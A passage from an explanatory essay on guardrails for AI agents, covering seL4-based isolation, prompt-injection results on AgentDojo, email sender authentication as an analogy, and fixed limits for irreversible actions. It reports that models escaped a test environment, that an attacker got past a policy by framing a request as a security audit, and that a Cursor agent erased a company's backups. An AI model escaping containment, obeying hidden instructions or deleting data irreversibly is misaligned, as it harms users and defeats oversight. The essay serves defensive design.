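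A limit is also only as strong as the software that enforces it. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment through a flaw in the program that was their only way out. Alhindi ran agents on seL4, a small operating system kernel whose designers have mathematically proved key security properties. Each agent starts with no access at all and can call only the tools its developer has connected it to. On AgentDojo, this setup reduced the attack success rate from 48% to 7% without a significant drop in completed tasks.

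That test is favorable because Alhindi took the permissions from the benchmark's own solutions, and a company wouldn't have a solution to every task in advance. The kernel also can't check whether a permitted action is right. It can block payments by an agent that reads supplier email, but an agent with permission to approve invoices can still approve a false one.

### Knowing who sent the message

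Email providers also use defenses that don't depend on a message's wording. With sender authentication, the owner of a domain, such as a company's web address, publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail or signs each message cryptographically. The recipient's provider can then check whether a message really came from that domain, and gives the domain a reputation based partly on how often people report its mail as spam.

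In 2022 Google began to require some form of authentication for mail sent to Gmail. In October 2023 it said that the number of unauthenticated messages its users received had fallen by 75%. Since 2024, anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses must also make it easy to unsubscribe from marketing mail and keep the rate of spam reports below 0.3%.

These figures don't show how much of the improvement in spam filtering came from authentication. Spammers can register and authenticate their own domains, and some of the 75% drop must come from legitimate senders who began to authenticate their mail. Gmail also filters the same messages by content.

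Authentication makes spamming harder, because a domain takes time to build a good reputation and loses it once people complain. Like other allowlists, this approach disadvantages honest new senders, because they have no reputation either.

Agent guardrails can authenticate requests in a similar way. In tests of HARD, an attacker got past a written policy by calling a request a security audit. In Alhindi's system, the kernel attaches a number to each tool call to identify the agent making it, and the agent can't change that number. A banking tool can therefore tell which agent approved a payment without relying on claims in the request.

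This wouldn't stop a genuine agent from following a hidden instruction, so the guardrail also needs to track where an instruction came from. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may influence a decision from a source with the authority to permit it. For example, a retrieved document can supply facts for a report but can't authorize the agent to send the report to someone else.

### Fixed limits for what can't be undone

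Developers can afford to learn from incidents when the incidents are cheap. If an agent deletes a file that the user can restore, the mistake costs a few minutes and provides a useful counterexample. If it deletes the only copy, one incident is already too many. Fixed limits therefore suit actions that nobody can undo, and learned rules suit the rest:

| | Fixed limit | Left to learned rules |
|---|---|---|
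| Files | The agent can't delete backups or anything outside its project | Which files in the project are safe to delete |
| Data | The agent can't send passwords anywhere, and new recipients need approval | Which documents usually go to which approved recipients |
| Payments | New payees and large amounts need approval | Which small payments look unusual |

Filling in the first column doesn't require predicting how an agent will go wrong. A limit on which files the agent can delete works the same way whether the agent was misled by a hidden instruction or a misnamed folder, or a new model misread its task. But the limit has to apply to the files themselves, not to the wording of commands.

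A commercial security product, Primary Response, divided the work in a similar way. Forrest and colleagues explain that its first layer blocked all forms of code injection, in which an attacker gets a program to run foreign code. Its second layer learned how each program normally used files and blocked file use that departed from the norm. The first layer also protected the second from mimicry attacks like Wagner and Soto's, which depend on code injection.

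Irreversibility should be enough on its own to trigger a fixed limit. The system in *Bounded Agents* instead combines it with two other factors, the extent of the possible damage and the sensitivity of the data, and asks for approval if the weighted total is above a threshold. Suppose each factor has a weight of one third and the threshold is 0.5. Deleting the only copy of someone's thesis might score 1 for irreversibility but 0.1 for each of the others. The total would be 0.4, so the agent could delete it without asking.

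Fixed limits also make agents less useful. Developers can keep the list short by making more actions reversible, as YoloFS does with file changes. They could also delay outgoing email for a few minutes. If an action can't be made reversible, the service that carries it out can enforce the limit. If PocketOS's hosting company had required a person to confirm the deletion of backups, the Cursor agent couldn't have erased them by itself, even if no agent had ever tried to delete backups before.
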